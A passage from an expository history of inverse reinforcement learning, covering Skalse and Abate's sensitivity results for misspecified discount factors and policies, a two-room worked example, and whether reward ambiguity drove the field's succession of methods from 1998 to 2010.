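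None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected a small error in these to be mostly harmless. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they replaced the yes-or-no standard with a distance between rewards. The distance ignores scale and potential shaping, and it is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They proved that an error of any size in the discount factor can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, which means the two are nearly unrelated.

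For example, in the two-room world, the true rewards are (1, 0) and the true discount factor is 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.51. Potential shaping with a factor of 0.51 does not change the model's predictions, so the observer can add any amount of it and still explain the behaviour perfectly. Suppose they use a potential of −1,000 for A and 0 for B. If an apprentice then plans with the resulting reward and the correct factor of 0.5, the shaping no longer cancels. It adds 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10 for every step that leads to A, so the apprentice goes to B.

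An observer who preferred small rewards would never have chosen a potential of −1,000. The theorem concerns what the data and the model guarantee, and it does not determine which of the equally good rewards to choose. Every choice of potential gives the same ranking of policies if the discount factor is right, but if it is slightly wrong, the tie-breaking rule determines whether the apprentice goes to the right room. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true reward stays among them, but assuming that it does is again a claim about the demonstrator.

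They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the reward. In the two-room world, a difference of 0.01 between the rooms' rewards produces a difference of only 0.005 between the Q-values, because the reward comes one step later and counts half as much. With $\alpha = 2$, a demonstrator with rewards (0.01, 0) therefore heads for A 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with rewards (0, 0.01) does so 49.75 per cent of the time. The two prefer opposite rooms, but telling either from a coin toss would take more than 100,000 observed choices. This example is less worrying than the one with the discount factor, because an apprentice that confused the two demonstrators would lose only 0.01 per step. The distance counts this mistake as very large because it ignores scale.

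### Did ambiguity drive the sequence?

The motives stated in papers from 1998 to 2010 only partly support a history in which each attempt to solve reward ambiguity improved on the last. Ng and Russell treated ambiguity as a key issue for all of their algorithms. Ramachandran and Amir wrote that a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single answer. Ziebart and colleagues complained that earlier work had no way to choose among matching behaviours.

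Other papers often mention ambiguity only briefly and focus on a different problem. Neu and Szepesvári mention that solutions are not unique, but say that the scaling of features led them to their algorithm. They consider the need to solve planning problems repeatedly to be the significant barrier. Ratliff and colleagues wanted to stop tuning terrain costs by hand, and developed LEARCH because their original method depended on good features. Syed and Schapire wanted to outperform a poor demonstrator, and the linear programme that followed mainly improved speed. Choi and Kim were concerned with demonstrators that see only part of the state. Even Ramachandran and Amir begin their list of advantages with not needing a complete policy or an infallible expert.

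The order of the methods is better evidence of researchers' aims than the papers' introductions, which are written to persuade. If the aim had been to remove ambiguity, each method should have left less of it than the one before. Ng and Russell's linear programme already returned a single reward in most cases in 2000. Abbeel and Ng stopped trying to find the reward in 2004, and the maximum-entropy weights of 2008 still left the level of $x + y$ undetermined. Only Dvijotham and Todorov could say that behaviour determined the costs uniquely, and they had changed the class of tasks to achieve this.

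Progress in scale and in the handling of mistakes is much easier to see. Ng and Russell ran their linear programme on a grid of 25 squares. Eight years later, Ziebart and colleagues used a Pittsburgh road network with more than 300,000 segments, and as far as they knew, no one had attempted a larger problem of this kind. Over the same period, methods went from requiring an optimal policy to penalising violations, then to allowing slack, and finally to assigning a probability to every action.

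Noise and ambiguity are hard to separate. Ziebart and colleagues call imperfect demonstrations a key concern, and in their account these demonstrations create the ambiguity that maximum entropy resolves. When the demonstrator behaves suboptimally, matching its feature totals requires a mixture of policies, and many different mixtures match. But if the demonstrator always goes to A, only one path matches, so there is no ambiguity to resolve.
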